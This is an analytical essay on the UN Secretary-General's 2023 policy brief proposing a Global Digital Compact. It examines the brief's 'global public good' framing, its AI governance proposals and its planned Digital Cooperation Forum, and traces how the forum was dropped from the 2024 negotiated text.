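# The UN's Policy Brief on a Global Digital Compact and the Digital Cooperation Forum It Proposed

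## What was Policy Brief 5, and did it call digital technology a global public good?

Policy Brief 5 is a May 2023 paper in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on how countries should cooperate over the internet, data and artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to *Our Common Agenda* (2023), a series of policy briefs he issued ahead of a summit of world leaders planned for 2024. Guterres also proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact. States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, without the forum.

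### How the UN got to a digital compact

The UN's work on internet policy goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The UN's telecoms agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), had asked for the summit in 1998, hoping that information technology could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. According to Altukhova (2023) of the SDG Lab in Geneva, the most controversial question was who should govern the internet. The summit left that question open and created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting where anyone with a stake in internet policy can discuss it without negotiating binding agreements. The General Assembly reviews the WSIS every ten years, most recently in 2025.

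Two models of governance were in dispute. In multilateral governance, governments decide among themselves, as they do when they write a treaty, while multi-stakeholder governance also includes companies, civil society, engineers and academics. Much of the internet is already governed by the multi-stakeholder model. ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates domain names, and volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write technical standards.

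In *The Global Digital Compact*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023) write that rich countries have historically warned that a body made up only of states would lead to censorship. Most developing countries worry instead that opening such a body to others gives company lobbyists more influence, and American dominance of ICANN has long troubled them. Participants from developing countries may also be unable to attend even when they are invited. In its 2025 review of the WSIS, the United Nations General Assembly acknowledged that a lack of money and technical capacity, along with weak institutions, holds back participants from many of these countries. However, Correa and colleagues add that developing countries disagree among themselves, and that most governments have come to accept some regulation since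 platforms failed to contain hate speech and misinformation.

Guterres began his own effort in July 2018 by convening a 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In June 2019 the panel recommended work on inclusion, skills, human rights, security and global cooperation. He turned its recommendations into a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, launched on 11 June 2020 according to the United Nations' *Update on Roadmap implementation* (2021). He appointed an envoy on technology in 2021.

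The Compact first appears in the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres's programme for reforming international cooperation. He suggested that governments, companies and civil society agree on it at a "Summit of the Future". He had September 2023 in mind for the summit, but states settled on September 2024. He also asked a High-level Advisory Board, led by former heads of state and government, how the world could better govern shared goods and risks. The board published its report in April 2023, and Guterres drew on it repeatedly in the brief.

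The brief came out while consultations on the Compact were still under way. In October 2022 the president of the General Assembly had appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda as co-facilitators, the diplomats who lead a UN negotiation and draft its text. They held sessions on eight themes between January and June 2023, and the brief's eight groups of objectives follow the same themes.

### Three divides and a "governance gap"

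Guterres opened the brief by describing the digital divide, using figures mostly from 2021 and 2022. About 5.3 billion people were online and 2.7 billion were not. In Europe, 89% of people used the internet, compared with 21% of women in low-income countries. A smartphone cost more than 40% of an average month's income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and Africans paid over three times the world average for mobile data.

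He added a data divide and an innovation divide. He argued that a few global players handle most of the world's data, and that many developing countries risk becoming "mere providers of raw data" that then pay for services built on it. On innovation, he cited UN trade figures from 2021 showing that the United States and China had half of the world's largest data centres, 70% of its AI talent and almost 90% of the market value of the biggest digital platforms.

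Guterres saw a "massive governance gap" behind all this. He wrote that it was "harder to bring a soft toy than an AI chatbot to market". Private firms develop the technology, governments trail behind, and few public bodies can compete for skilled staff.

Altukhova counts more than 20 UN bodies and forums that already deal with digital matters. E-commerce talks happen on the margins of the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization handles digital health, and both ITU and UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, work on AI ethics. Guterres complained that these discussions were fragmented and irregular, with too little exchange between them, and he proposed the forum as a remedy.

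### Eight groups of objectives

The Compact was to be a hybrid of the two models. States would start and lead it, other stakeholders would take full part, and any company or organisation wishing to help carry it out would first have to endorse its principles and align its own policies with them. For its content Guterres suggested eight groups of objectives, each with actions attached:

- Connectivity and skills: connect every school by 2030, and raise the target for pledges to an ITU-led coalition to $100 billion.
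- Digital cooperation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030: reserve an agreed share of aid for digital projects and publish 90% of the data needed to track the goals.
- Human rights: set up an advisory mechanism, run by the UN's human rights office, to give practical guidance on technology.
- The internet: avoid blanket shutdowns, protect critical infrastructure from attack and uphold net neutrality, the rule that networks treat all traffic alike.
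- Trust and security: write common standards and industry codes on harmful content.
- Data protection: guarantee privacy by law, and consider a separate Global Data Compact by 2030.
- AI and other emerging technologies: see below.
- Global digital commons: share regulatory experience and follow up on the whole agreement, chiefly through the forum.

The list combines specific numbers with very weak wording. States would "commit to" some things and only "consider" others, including a declaration on data rights and bans on technologies whose effects cannot be justified under human rights law.

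### The AI proposals

The digital passage of *Our Common Agenda* mentioned AI only in its closing sentence, which said the Compact could promote AI regulation. Two years later, in the brief, published a few months after ChatGPT's release, Guterres called AI one of three urgent areas. He wrote that companies were racing to release AI systems before their outputs were explainable or reliable and before anyone had fully assessed the consequences. More than 100 sets of ethical principles already existed, many of them calling for human oversight and the ability to shut a system down. He wanted these harmonised across borders, and he wrote that industry could not be left to regulate itself.

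Guterres's first proposal was that member states and industry "urgently launch" a joint global research effort to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. People can understand how an interpretable system reaches its outputs, and an aligned system pursues what people want from it. He also asked states to consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance.

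The second was a fund, an idea he took from the High-level Advisory Board. It would pay for research and preparedness on "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution", meaning dangers to humanity's survival. He asked states only to consider it. He named no sum, donors or host institution, and the research effort had no budget either.

The advisory body was the most developed of the three. Experts from member states, UN agencies, industry, universities and civil society would meet regularly to examine how countries and companies were governing AI. They could publish their conclusions and recommend ways to align safety and ethical standards, including options for internationally agreed measures, but they could not impose anything. The official text places this body under the "Global Data Compact", which is probably a mistake for "Global Digital Compact". The Data Compact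 was a separate proposal with a 2030 deadline, and making an AI body wait for it would have made little sense given the stated urgency.

Guterres added smaller items: guidelines for particular sectors, public records of harm that AI systems cause, and training for regulators and judges.

### Where the phrase "global public good" comes from

Paragraph 31 of the brief is the passage most easily read as saying that digital technology is a global public good. In it, Guterres wrote that digital technologies are "similar to natural resources such as air and water" in that people depend on their being available worldwide and they reach their full potential only when shared. In paragraph 32 he gave examples that already work this way. Internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, rest on open standards, and volunteer communities maintain much of the open-source software that runs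 them. He called such things "public goods" and warned that attacks and neglect threaten them. In paragraph 46 he called the internet a "unique and irreplaceable global public asset".

Policy Brief 5 did not call digital technology a global public good. The phrase "global public good" does not appear in the numbered paragraphs, and the plural appears in a footnote about pooling data.

The phrase "global public good" comes from *Our Common Agenda*, the United Nations report in which Guterres wrote that the internet "is a global public good that should benefit everyone, everywhere." The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy had made a narrower claim in *The Public Core of the Internet* (2015), which applied the term to the internet's key protocols and infrastructure and asked states not to interfere with them. Altukhova's summary of *Our Common Agenda* uses the term more broadly,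 saying that Guterres calls "the digital domain" a global public good, which would also include phones, platforms and chatbots. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society group, wants the internet governed as a global public good partly to challenge corporate power.

### Two tests

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily keep others from using it. A global public good has both properties across borders. The table applies both tests to water, one of Guterres's two comparisons, and to three digital examples.

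| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can someone keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | With difficulty at a river, easily at a metered tap |
| An open internet protocol | No | No, anyone may read the specification and build on it |
| A mobile data plan | Yes, when the network is busy | Yes, the operator can cut off a customer |
| A proprietary AI model | Hardly for the model itself, yes for the chips that run it | Yes, the owner decides who gets access |

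Water is an odd comparison because it fails the first test. What a farmer pumps out upstream never reaches the farmer downstream, so unlimited sharing ruins the resource, and use has to be restrained through quotas, prices or rules about who may draw how much. An open protocol needs no such restraint, because each new user takes nothing from the others and makes the network more useful to them. Protocols are hard to maintain, though, since people who never pay or help still benefit. Guterres's remark about neglect describes this standard public-goods problem well, and paragraph 32 is much more convincing than paragraph 31.

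A data plan, unlike the internet's protocols, is close to an ordinary private good, and the brief's own figures show that some people are priced out. Governments can also cut off a whole population at once, which is why Guterres asked them to avoid blanket shutdowns. Even if the protocols are a public good, 2.7 billion people were not using them in 2023. Guterres was stating an aim when he wrote that the internet "should" benefit everyone.

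The public-good analogy mostly fails for a proprietary AI model. The model is non-rival in the sense that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easy to copy. But each query uses scarce computing power, and the owner can keep the weights secret and turn away any customer. Publishing the weights removes much of the exclusion, though somebody still has to pay for the computers. The safety research that Guterres proposed fits the definition of a public good better than AI does. A published finding helps every developer, and each developer has a reason to let a competitor pay for it. Guterres could have used this to make a strong public-goods argument for joint funding, but he didn't.

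A defender of the framing might reply that the UN never meant the economists' definition. That is fair. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres conceded that the terms "lack agreed definitions" and listed clean water among national public goods, next to street lighting. His test for a global one was that no state can adequately provide it alone and that it concerns all of humanity. A working internet passes easily, and safe AI arguably does too. But this looser test supports only the conclusion that states should cooperate. It leaves open who owns the thing, who may charge for it and who gains most from sharing. (He also wrote there that better governance of such goods "does not require new institutions", which is hard to square with the annual forum he proposed two years later.)

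### The critics on market power

Critics from the global South objected most strongly on ownership. Anita Gurumurthy, Nandini Chami and three colleagues at IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital justice, replied in Bot Populi about a week after the brief appeared. They agreed with most of the diagnosis but objected that the remedies did not match it. Guterres had called self-regulation insufficient, then relied on voluntary codes for platforms and on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which nobody can enforce. The AI body would only advise, while large companies' models operate across borders without international rules.

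Gurumurthy and colleagues most sharply criticized the "data commons", Guterres's plan to pool data across borders for development. They pointed out that companies can build proprietary AI on the pooled data and sell it back to the countries that supplied it, and that corporate interests have captured shared data in food and health before. Sharing data can still seem harmless because it is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others. The critics wanted rules on who benefits before any data was pooled. Guterres had left the hard questions about data to the later Data Compact.

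Correa and colleagues reached a similar verdict in December 2023. They thought Guterres recognised that a few firms and states dominate the digital economy but proposed no mechanism to counter it. He could have backed national competition rules, or principles for taxing companies that earn money in a country without having an office there. The brief leaves out technology transfer and mentions intellectual property only as something to respect in full, although patents and copyright can stop poorer countries from catching up. They also objected that Guterres addressed many of his actions to "all stakeholders", which puts a technology giant and a village association under the same duty and so blurs the giant's responsibilities. They asked for a conflict-of-interest policy and for commitments specifically for companies, such as investing in areas with poor coverage.

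The brief includes some real but indirect checks on market power, so "no mechanism" is slightly too strong. Guterres wanted regulators to coordinate on competition and tax, and he asked for data portability and interoperability, which make it easier to leave a dominant platform. But the brief listed coordination as an objective without attaching any action to it, and a non-binding agreement among states could not have forced a company to do anything. The critics were right on their main charge, that the brief describes concentrated ownership as the problem and leaves it in place. Comparing technology to water and air, which nobody owns, makes that easier to miss.

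### What became of the wording

The comparison with air and water was not carried into the negotiations. In the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April and the first full text that states received, the co-facilitators called the internet a "critical global resource". They spoke of public goods only in the narrower term "digital public goods", meaning software, data, standards and content that anyone can freely use and adapt. Guterres had used that term in much the same sense in remarks that the United Nations published in May 2023. A South Centre commentary (2024) described the draft's references to digital public goods and data commons as significant because they took digital cooperation beyond the older WSIS agenda of internet governance.

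States changed the wording again before adopting the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* that September. The final text calls the internet a "critical global facility". It also replaces the zero draft's reference to reusing data "for public good" with "public benefit". It keeps digital public goods and adds open AI models, which come closer than other kinds of AI to passing the two tests, to the list of examples.

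Neither text calls digital technology as a whole a global public good. But Guterres told the Internet Governance Forum later in 2024 that the Compact broke new ground because it would "recognize technology as a global public good". This claim was broader than the one he made about the internet in 2021, and states had not agreed to either claim.

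## How would the Digital Cooperation Forum have worked, and who opposed it?

The forum was the most controversial idea in the brief, according to William Drake, who moderated the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's online seminar *The UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024). In the brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), Guterres gave the forum and the rest of the follow-up plan about three pages (paragraphs 56 to 68).

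### What Guterres proposed

The Summit of the Future would have asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum once a year. He gave it six functions:

- review how governments and others were carrying out the Compact
- help existing digital bodies work together and avoid repeating each other
- share evidence on the main digital trends
- pool lessons about regulation across borders
- identify new problems and gaps in governance, and promote solutions
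- highlight priorities for governments, companies and civil society

Guterres called the structure "hub-and-spoke". The forum was the hub, and the spokes were existing bodies that would continue their current work. ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force would keep their roles, and the IGF would keep internet governance. The IGF's Leadership Panel, a new group meant to increase the IGF's impact, could pass its results to the hub. Bodies that the brief proposed, such as the AI advisory body, would also become spokes.

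An advisory group would help prepare the forum's agenda. Its members would come from states, the UN and outside government, and would rotate every two years. The UN's regional economic commissions could hold consultations beforehand. The Secretariat would write an annual progress report, using an online platform where anyone with a stake could contribute. A trust fund could pay for civil society groups to take part, for a public data portal and for fellowships modelled on the UN's disarmament fellowships.

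The forum would publish maps, charts and short policy notes, but would not negotiate anything. Guterres also hoped it would lead to practical projects such as a global network of digital regulators, similar to the network that antitrust officials from 14 jurisdictions started in 2001.

The policy brief didn't specify a venue or budget for the forum, how large the advisory group would be, or who would choose its members.

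### One issue through the whole cycle

The brief has no worked example, but national AI rules can serve as a hypothetical one. One country might require companies to test chatbots before release, while a second relies on voluntary codes and a third has no rules because it lacks the staff to write them.

The AI advisory body would compare these approaches during the year and publish its view of how to make them compatible. Governments, companies and campaigners would upload their own accounts to the platform. The Secretariat would use this material to assess who had kept the Compact's commitments, such as a promise to record harm from AI systems, and put the results in its annual report. A regional commission might add that several of its members had no staff who could test a model. The advisory group would notice the same gap in several places and put it on the agenda.

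At the forum, regulators would describe what had worked, companies would complain about the differences between countries that cost them most, and civil society groups would argue with both. There would be no vote, but the meeting might lead to a policy note listing which countries recorded AI harm and suggesting a common form for recording it. The third country could copy the form, and a UN agency could train its officials to use it. If everyone ignored the note, the next annual report would show no progress, and that publicity was the only pressure the forum could apply.

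### The case for a hub

Annex I of the brief supports Guterres's complaint that discussions were scattered, at least on AI. ITU runs an annual AI summit, UNESCO has a forum on AI ethics and another, with China, on AI in education, and a group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons. The Global Partnership on AI meets outside the UN. ICANN's staff objected in their *UN Secretary General Policy Report* (2023) that Guterres gave no evidence that discussions were "fragmented" or "irregular", and that the internet had worked well for decades. But the internet can work well even if AI and data policy are uncoordinated, and the annex is decent evidence that nobody was coordinating them.

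Advocates also argued, in Drake's summary, that agreements among a few governments give most of the world no voice, so there should be an inclusive place to discuss new issues. At the same seminar, however, Anriette Esterhuysen of APC argued that following up the Compact through a second track in New York would split the effort of developing countries, which already send people to WSIS meetings in Geneva. The trust fund might have eased this a little, but Guterres named no sum and mentioned only fellowships and civil society.

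The best argument for the Forum was that it would review progress more often than WSIS does. No court or treaty body would police a non-binding Compact, and full WSIS reviews are ten years apart. Guterres told states in June 2023 that the "exponential acceleration" of technology made cooperation more important, according to Macau Business' *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*. If he was right about the speed, ten years is far too long to wait, and an annual report on specific commitments would have been useful even if the meeting itself added little.

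Named supporters are hard to find outside the UN. The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's announcement of *Function Follows Form*, a June 2023 seminar on the forum, described Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, as the forum's main champion and added that the proposal had "yet to garner support". The High-level Advisory Board wanted something similar but proposed a global commission on digitalisation. Later in 2023, Fiona Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet policy for almost 20 years, wrote for the transatlantic think tank CEPA that support was "non-existent" after months of lobbying by Gill. She was a committed opponent, so she may have understated the support. Some governments dislike the IGF's openness and may have quietly welcomed an alternative, but neither account names a government that publicly supported the forum.

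### Duplication of the IGF

The most common objection was that the UN already had a similar forum, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). auDA, the organisation that runs Australia's .au domain, argued in 2023 that the IGF already discussed the proposed issues and could do much of the proposed forum's work if governments funded it and took part. Drake thought the new forum would largely repeat the IGF's agenda in a more top-down way. Participants in a workshop at the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG) raised the same concern, according to EuroDIG's *Let's promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023).

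As proposed, the Digital Cooperation Forum looks similar to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the Secretary-General already convenes. The main difference is that the new forum would have reviewed a specific agreement, the Global Digital Compact, using a report from the Secretariat.

The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network went further in its *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) and asked whether the forum would replace the IGF. The network advises a coalition of democracies, so this was not the governments' own position. Guterres had answered the question in paragraph 63 of the policy brief, where he kept the IGF as the spoke for internet governance. At the European workshop, Gill also stressed the close link between the IGF and the Compact.

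That settles whether the new forum would have replaced the IGF, but only partly settles whether the two would have overlapped. The IGF has long covered more than domain names and protocols. Its October 2023 meeting in Kyoto, which 6,279 people attended in person, covered AI, cybersecurity and human rights. If the IGF kept all those subjects, the two forums would hold many of the same discussions, but if it gave them up to the new forum, it would lose much of what draws people. Guterres didn't say which he had in mind, and the critics were right to press him.

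They also feared for the IGF's survival. Its mandate was up for renewal in 2025, and the Columbia announcement warned that a more intergovernmental alternative could complicate the renewal. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy researcher, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Importance of the Internet Governance Forum* that a competing venue would strain the limited resources of the engineers and non-governmental groups who attend these meetings, though he was discussing the Compact process as a whole.

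Supporters of a new forum replied that the IGF was not "action-oriented" enough. *Food for thought* (2023), by Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, reported this argument and answered that the Leadership Panel already gave the IGF better links with other UN bodies. The group conceded that the IGF would need more money to take on work for the Compact.

auDA conceded rather more. The IGF's working methods "do not aim to drive policy convergence", it wrote, and the IGF needed to do better at engaging governments, poorer countries and business. It added that none of the existing internet institutions was designed for the full range of digital problems. These are more or less the gaps Guterres wanted to fill. auDA's answer was to improve the IGF gradually and try out targeted new arrangements where a specific problem called for them, which is a reasonable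 way to limit the risk but leaves open who would bring the policies closer together.

The Internet Governance Forum had its own plan for the review work. It would add a track on the Compact to its annual meeting, where UN agencies could present progress reports, and finish with a debate on "The State of Global Digital Cooperation" between the Secretary-General and leaders from different sectors. This would have reproduced much of the proposed forum without a second annual meeting. The plan is probably the best evidence for the duplication objection, since it shows that the review work didn't need a new institution.

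### Does the technical community need its own seat?

Guterres wrote that the forum would support "tripartite engagement" among governments, the private sector and civil society. The technical community, meaning the organisations and engineers that run and standardise the internet, was not a separate participant. Gill said in June 2023 that civil society "includes all the actors from the technical community, academia".

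Some of those actors objected strongly. In August, Sally Costerton, Paul Wilson and John Curran (2023) called the Compact "a top-down attempt to minimize the role of the technical community". Costerton was the interim head of ICANN, and Wilson and Curran ran APNIC and ARIN, the registries that hand out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region and North America. They argued that engineers have a different job from campaigners because engineers keep the network running, and that the UN had recognised this since 2005. They cited the Tunis Agenda, which created the IGF, and the outcome of the ten-year WSIS review in 2015.

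The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who generally support ICANN's model and describe themselves as "not big fans of the UN", thought this was silly. They argued that the UN can sort people into whatever categories it likes at a voluntary discussion meeting, but cannot impose those categories on ICANN or the address registries. They also doubted that the boundaries between the categories were real, since many of the internet's engineers began in universities and later worked with business.

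They also argued that Gill's grouping was close to the 2005 Tunis Agenda, because paragraph 35 gives roles to states, the private sector and civil society, and paragraph 36 places the technical and academic communities "within those stakeholder groups". They added that governments had used those categories to reserve public policy for themselves, which made the Tunis Agenda an odd text for defenders of shared governance to rely on.

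The academics are right about the 2005 text, although they overlooked the international organisations that paragraph 35 also lists. The 2015 text supports Costerton, Wilson and Curran, because it names "the technical and academic communities" separately from civil society. Guterres therefore dropped a distinction that states had accepted in 2015, and he gave no reason for doing so.

How much this mattered in practice would have depended on the advisory group. If civil society had a fixed number of seats, engineers would have competed for them with human rights groups, which know much less about routing and domain names. But Guterres never fixed the number, and he was inconsistent about who the three parties were. In paragraph 66, the "tripartite" advisory group has a different set of three, made up of state, non-state and UN members. He also offered the International Labour Organization (ILO)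 as a model, where the three parties are governments, employers and workers. Gurumurthy and colleagues, the critics from IT for Change, pointed out that the ILO has rules for nominating its non-government representatives, while the proposed forum had none. Adding a category for engineers would have been easier than deciding who speaks for each category, a question that received little attention in the dispute over the technical community.

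### Government control and New York

Writing for CEPA in July 2023, Alexander objected mainly that Guterres put governments in charge and that Russia and China would use the forum to promote a censored internet. She recalled a meeting in Dubai a decade earlier, where both countries and several Arab governments had tried to give the ITU power to regulate the internet. She wrote that the new forum would move the discussion to New York, "a venue mired in politics, not solutions".

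Some of this has a basis in the text. States were to lead the Compact, and Guterres described the follow-up as a "networked multilateral arrangement". But the brief names no venue for the forum. New York was a fair guess, because the Secretary-General works there, but Alexander presented it as part of the plan. Her suggestion that Guterres "seems to support this authoritarian bid" is also hard to accept, because he opposed blanket shutdowns and wanted to reinforce multi-stakeholder governance of the internet. The Freedom Online Coalition's advisers made a similar mistake when they wrote that the brief treated the multi-stakeholder model "as nonexistent".

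Alexander also mistakenly wrote that the forum would have 26 objectives, but the proposal gave it six functions. Guterres suggested 26 objectives for the Compact as a whole, and Alexander's examples, such as net neutrality and connectivity targets, come from that list.

The Internet Governance Project considered the fear of a UN takeover out of date, because the UN can act only when major governments agree, and they don't agree about the internet. It saw more danger in states acting on their own, such as Britain, which was considering a ban on end-to-end encryption. Komaitis accepted that the UN could not take over the internet but thought the Compact could still become a "new normative force". This is a better version of Alexander's worry, because a forum with no formal power can still influence which policies look normal, and governments would have had an advantage in one that they led.

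The consultations on the Compact gave civil society some reason for distrust. The coalition's advisers reported that organisers had cut the thematic sessions from six hours to three, starting with the one on human rights, and that campaigners had complained in writing about the preference given to governments, UN agencies and companies. The advisers found New York delegations more politicised than those elsewhere, and staffed by generalist diplomats rather than specialists. The same UN offices would presumably have organised the forum, though it might not have worked the same way.

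### The brief came too early

The brief is dated 25 April 2023, five days before Gill's office closed its written consultation and well before the co-facilitators finished theirs. auDA concluded that Guterres could not have taken all the contributions into account. The coalition's advisers accused him of setting the agenda unilaterally. A speaker at another session of the European dialogue, recorded in EuroDIG's *How can the Global Digital Compact prevent Internet fragmentation?* (2023), wondered whether he had pre-empted a process that belonged to the General Assembly.

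Guterres's defence is in paragraph 70, where he called his ideas "neither exclusive nor exhaustive" and offered them as a basis for discussion. States had invited him to contribute to the summit, and they were free to ignore him. But ICANN's staff noted that participants in the consultations had strongly supported the IGF and hardly discussed a new forum, and that the UN offered no way to comment on the brief. The timing was a mistake, though a less serious one than the gaps in the design, because if Guterres had waited two months, he could have answered the objections about the IGF and the technical community before publishing.

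Nigel Hickson, a British official who worked on internet governance, said publicly at the European session that "many of us governments" had a lot of concerns about the brief. He didn't single out the forum, and he still hoped for a good Compact that would complement the work of ICANN and the IGF.

### Critics who wanted something stronger

Gurumurthy and colleagues, by contrast, thought the forum would "magnify all the flaws" of the IGF, because it would be another open discussion that never led to policy. They doubted that including small firms and start-ups, as Guterres suggested, would stop large companies from setting the agenda. They also asked whether the forum was meant to be the "enhanced cooperation" promised in the Tunis Agenda, which was supposed to let governments make internet policy on an equal footing. Governments had never agreed on how to set it up.

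Giving the forum more power would have confirmed Alexander's fears, but a forum closer to the IGF would have strengthened the case for using the IGF instead. Guterres chose a compromise between the two that hardly anyone outside the UN was asking for.

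## When did the forum disappear, and where did its tasks go?

The zero draft of 1 April 2024 did not include the forum. States began negotiating the text later that month, so no draft they negotiated contained it. The forum was also missing from two papers that the co-facilitators issued in September 2023 and February 2024.

### From the brief to the zero draft

The earlier of the two is the Issues Paper, a three-page United Nations (2023) document dated 1 September. It summarised the spring consultations without mentioning the forum, though it accepted much of Guterres's diagnosis. It acknowledged a need for better coordination within the UN and, because technology was changing quickly, for "regular review and follow-up mechanisms". But it also reported that participants had stressed that the Compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes", and it found broad consensus that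 the IGF should keep a key role.

The omission is weaker evidence than Alexander suggested when she wrote in CEPA's *Internet to the UN Hands Off* that the summary "notably avoids" the forum. Guterres published the brief in May, when the eight thematic sessions on the United Nations timeline were about half over, so participants had little chance to discuss the forum. A summary of those sessions could leave it out without anyone having rejected it.

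Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's as co-facilitator in October. On 23 February 2024 the co-facilitators circulated "possible structural elements", an outline of the Compact without proposed wording. CADE's *Possible elements of the Global Digital Compact outlined by co-facilitators* summarises the section on follow-up as a call to monitor progress, improve coordination, build on existing mechanisms and avoid duplication, and that summary does not mention a forum either.

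Some governments still thought the idea was open for discussion. Two delegations mentioned the forum by name at the consultations on 29 February, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). Bangladesh supported it and, according to an automatically generated record of the United Nations session, wanted an annual meeting to check progress on the Compact's commitments. The United States delegate, quoted in Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024), rejected "new institutions or duplicative processes like the proposed Digital Cooperation Forum" and asked states to strengthen the WSIS process and the IGF instead.

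The zero draft followed a month later. The co-facilitators told states that they had based it on the February outline and on what delegations had said and written since, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). It is the first document that clearly left out the forum on purpose, because it was the text the co-facilitators were asking states to adopt. The May and June revisions did not restore the forum.

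### Why it was dropped

The co-facilitators gave no reason for the forum's disappearance in either the Issues Paper or the zero draft, so any account of the cause is an inference. At the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information seminar in April 2024, Drake recalled "strong opposition from stakeholders" and said that the concept "dropped away" while attention moved to AI. He had criticised the forum himself, but the order of events supports his account. IGF participants had written to UN leaders asking them to strengthen the IGF, and Chris Buckridge, a member of ICANN's board, said at the same seminar that the draft showed the co-facilitators "have been listening".

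It is harder to show that governments caused the forum to be dropped. Digital Watch lists 16 states and groups that wanted the follow-up to use existing institutions, avoid duplication or improve coordination, including the EU, Russia, India, Britain, and the G77 and China. Many of these positions were compatible with the forum. The Group of 77 (2024), a coalition of developing countries that often makes joint statements with China, welcomed the outline's promise to "build on existing mechanisms and avoid duplication". Bangladesh aligned itself with that statement and endorsed the forum in the same speech, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two.

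The EU's public statements are also less hostile to the Digital Cooperation Forum than they look. In December 2023, *EU Statement* (2023) described the IGF as the "premier independent forum" for outside input on internet governance, and in February 2024, *EU Statement* (2024) called it the "key global platform" for the subject. Neither statement names the Digital Cooperation Forum, and both are consistent with Guterres's position, since he had left internet governance with the IGF.

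Russia's and China's positions fit badly with Alexander's warning that the two would exploit the forum. Russia is on Digital Watch's list and also disputed that the world urgently needed supranational bodies to regulate AI. China called for a central UN role in AI, but the session record's summary of its speech does not mention the forum. The two may have said something different in private, but Bangladesh seems to have been the only state that publicly defended the idea at the February session.

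The American objection is the clearest on record, but it came six days after the outline and six months after the Issues Paper, so it cannot explain those omissions unless American diplomats had already raised it privately. In 2023, Alexander had complained in *Deja Vu Is the UN Attempting to Take Over the Internet* that the position of the Biden administration and its European allies "remains unknown".

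Money may have played a part too. Drake told the seminar that the UN was shutting down parts of its Geneva offices because it couldn't pay the bills. That was a bad time to propose another annual meeting, but nobody on the panel connected the UN's finances to the forum. The simplest explanation is that the forum had many critics and almost no governments willing to argue for it, so the co-facilitators had nothing to gain by putting it in the draft.

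### Where the six functions went

The zero draft kept most of the forum's tasks but divided them among several arrangements. States weakened some of these as they revised the text in May and June. The table tracks the four most important arrangements.

| | Zero draft (1 April 2024) | Revision 1 (15 May) | Revision 2 (26 June) | Adopted Compact (22 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level review | Every two years from the General Assembly's 80th session | One meeting, at the 81st session | At the 82nd session, frequency to be settled later | At the 82nd session |
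| Secretary-General's report | Every year from 2025 | Every year from 2026 | From 2026, to prepare for the review | Progress report for the review |
| Coordinating office | New office in the Secretariat, with staff in Geneva | Proposal for an office that absorbs the technology envoy's | Proposal for a "lean office" on the same basis | Proposal for an office on the same basis |
| AI meeting | Annual dialogue of experts from all sectors | Annual contact group of government experts | Annual dialogue of member states | Dialogue of governments and all relevant stakeholders |

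The United Nations zero draft moved the forum's first function, reviewing the Compact, to a high-level meeting every two years, where states would adopt a "Progress Declaration" they had negotiated beforehand. The meeting would be less frequent than the forum but more ambitious in one respect, since the forum would not have negotiated any text.

Opponents noticed the resemblance when members of an ICANN mailing list discussed the United Nations draft in early April. Amrita Choudhury wrote that "it is feared" the review was "a way to bring back" the forum. She wanted the IGF and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that follows up on the WSIS, to do the review. Drake also thought that the review and the annual AI meeting together sounded "a bit like" the old proposal.

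The revisions removed most of the grounds for this fear, which was reasonable in April. In revision 1 the co-facilitators cut the declaration and replaced the series with a single meeting, and in revision 2 they postponed that meeting by another year. The eighty-second session begins in September 2027, three years after states adopted the Compact. Under Guterres's plan, a forum could have met two or three times by then.

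The Secretary-General's report took over another of the forum's functions, sharing evidence on digital trends. For AI, the co-facilitators gave this task to a new scientific panel, which was to report every six months under the zero draft and once a year under revision 2. The zero draft also included a portal where states and others could describe their progress every year, much like the online platform in the brief. Revision 1 dropped the portal and instead invited states to cover the Compact in the voluntary reports they already write on the Sustainable Development Goals. States also asked the Secretary-General for an "implementation map" showing who was contributing to which commitments, with possible target dates.

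The office took over the job of coordinating existing bodies. Its critics at the Columbia seminar accepted that coordination was poor but doubted that an office in New York would improve it. Esterhuysen thought it "naive" to expect one central mechanism to coordinate subjects as far apart as food security and cybersecurity, and suggested basing the follow-up in Geneva with a liaison in New York. Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce compared the plan to a new manager who copes with a growing staff by making everyone report to the chief executive. Revision 1 dropped the proposed staff in Geneva, and revision 2 left the location to be settled in the Secretary-General's proposal.

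The co-facilitators divided the forum's exchange of regulatory experience by subject. National online safety bodies would collaborate regularly, states would hold consultations on rules for moving data across borders, and a separate meeting would cover AI regulation. A regulator with a problem that involved all three, such as a chatbot trained on children's data, would have to raise it in several places.

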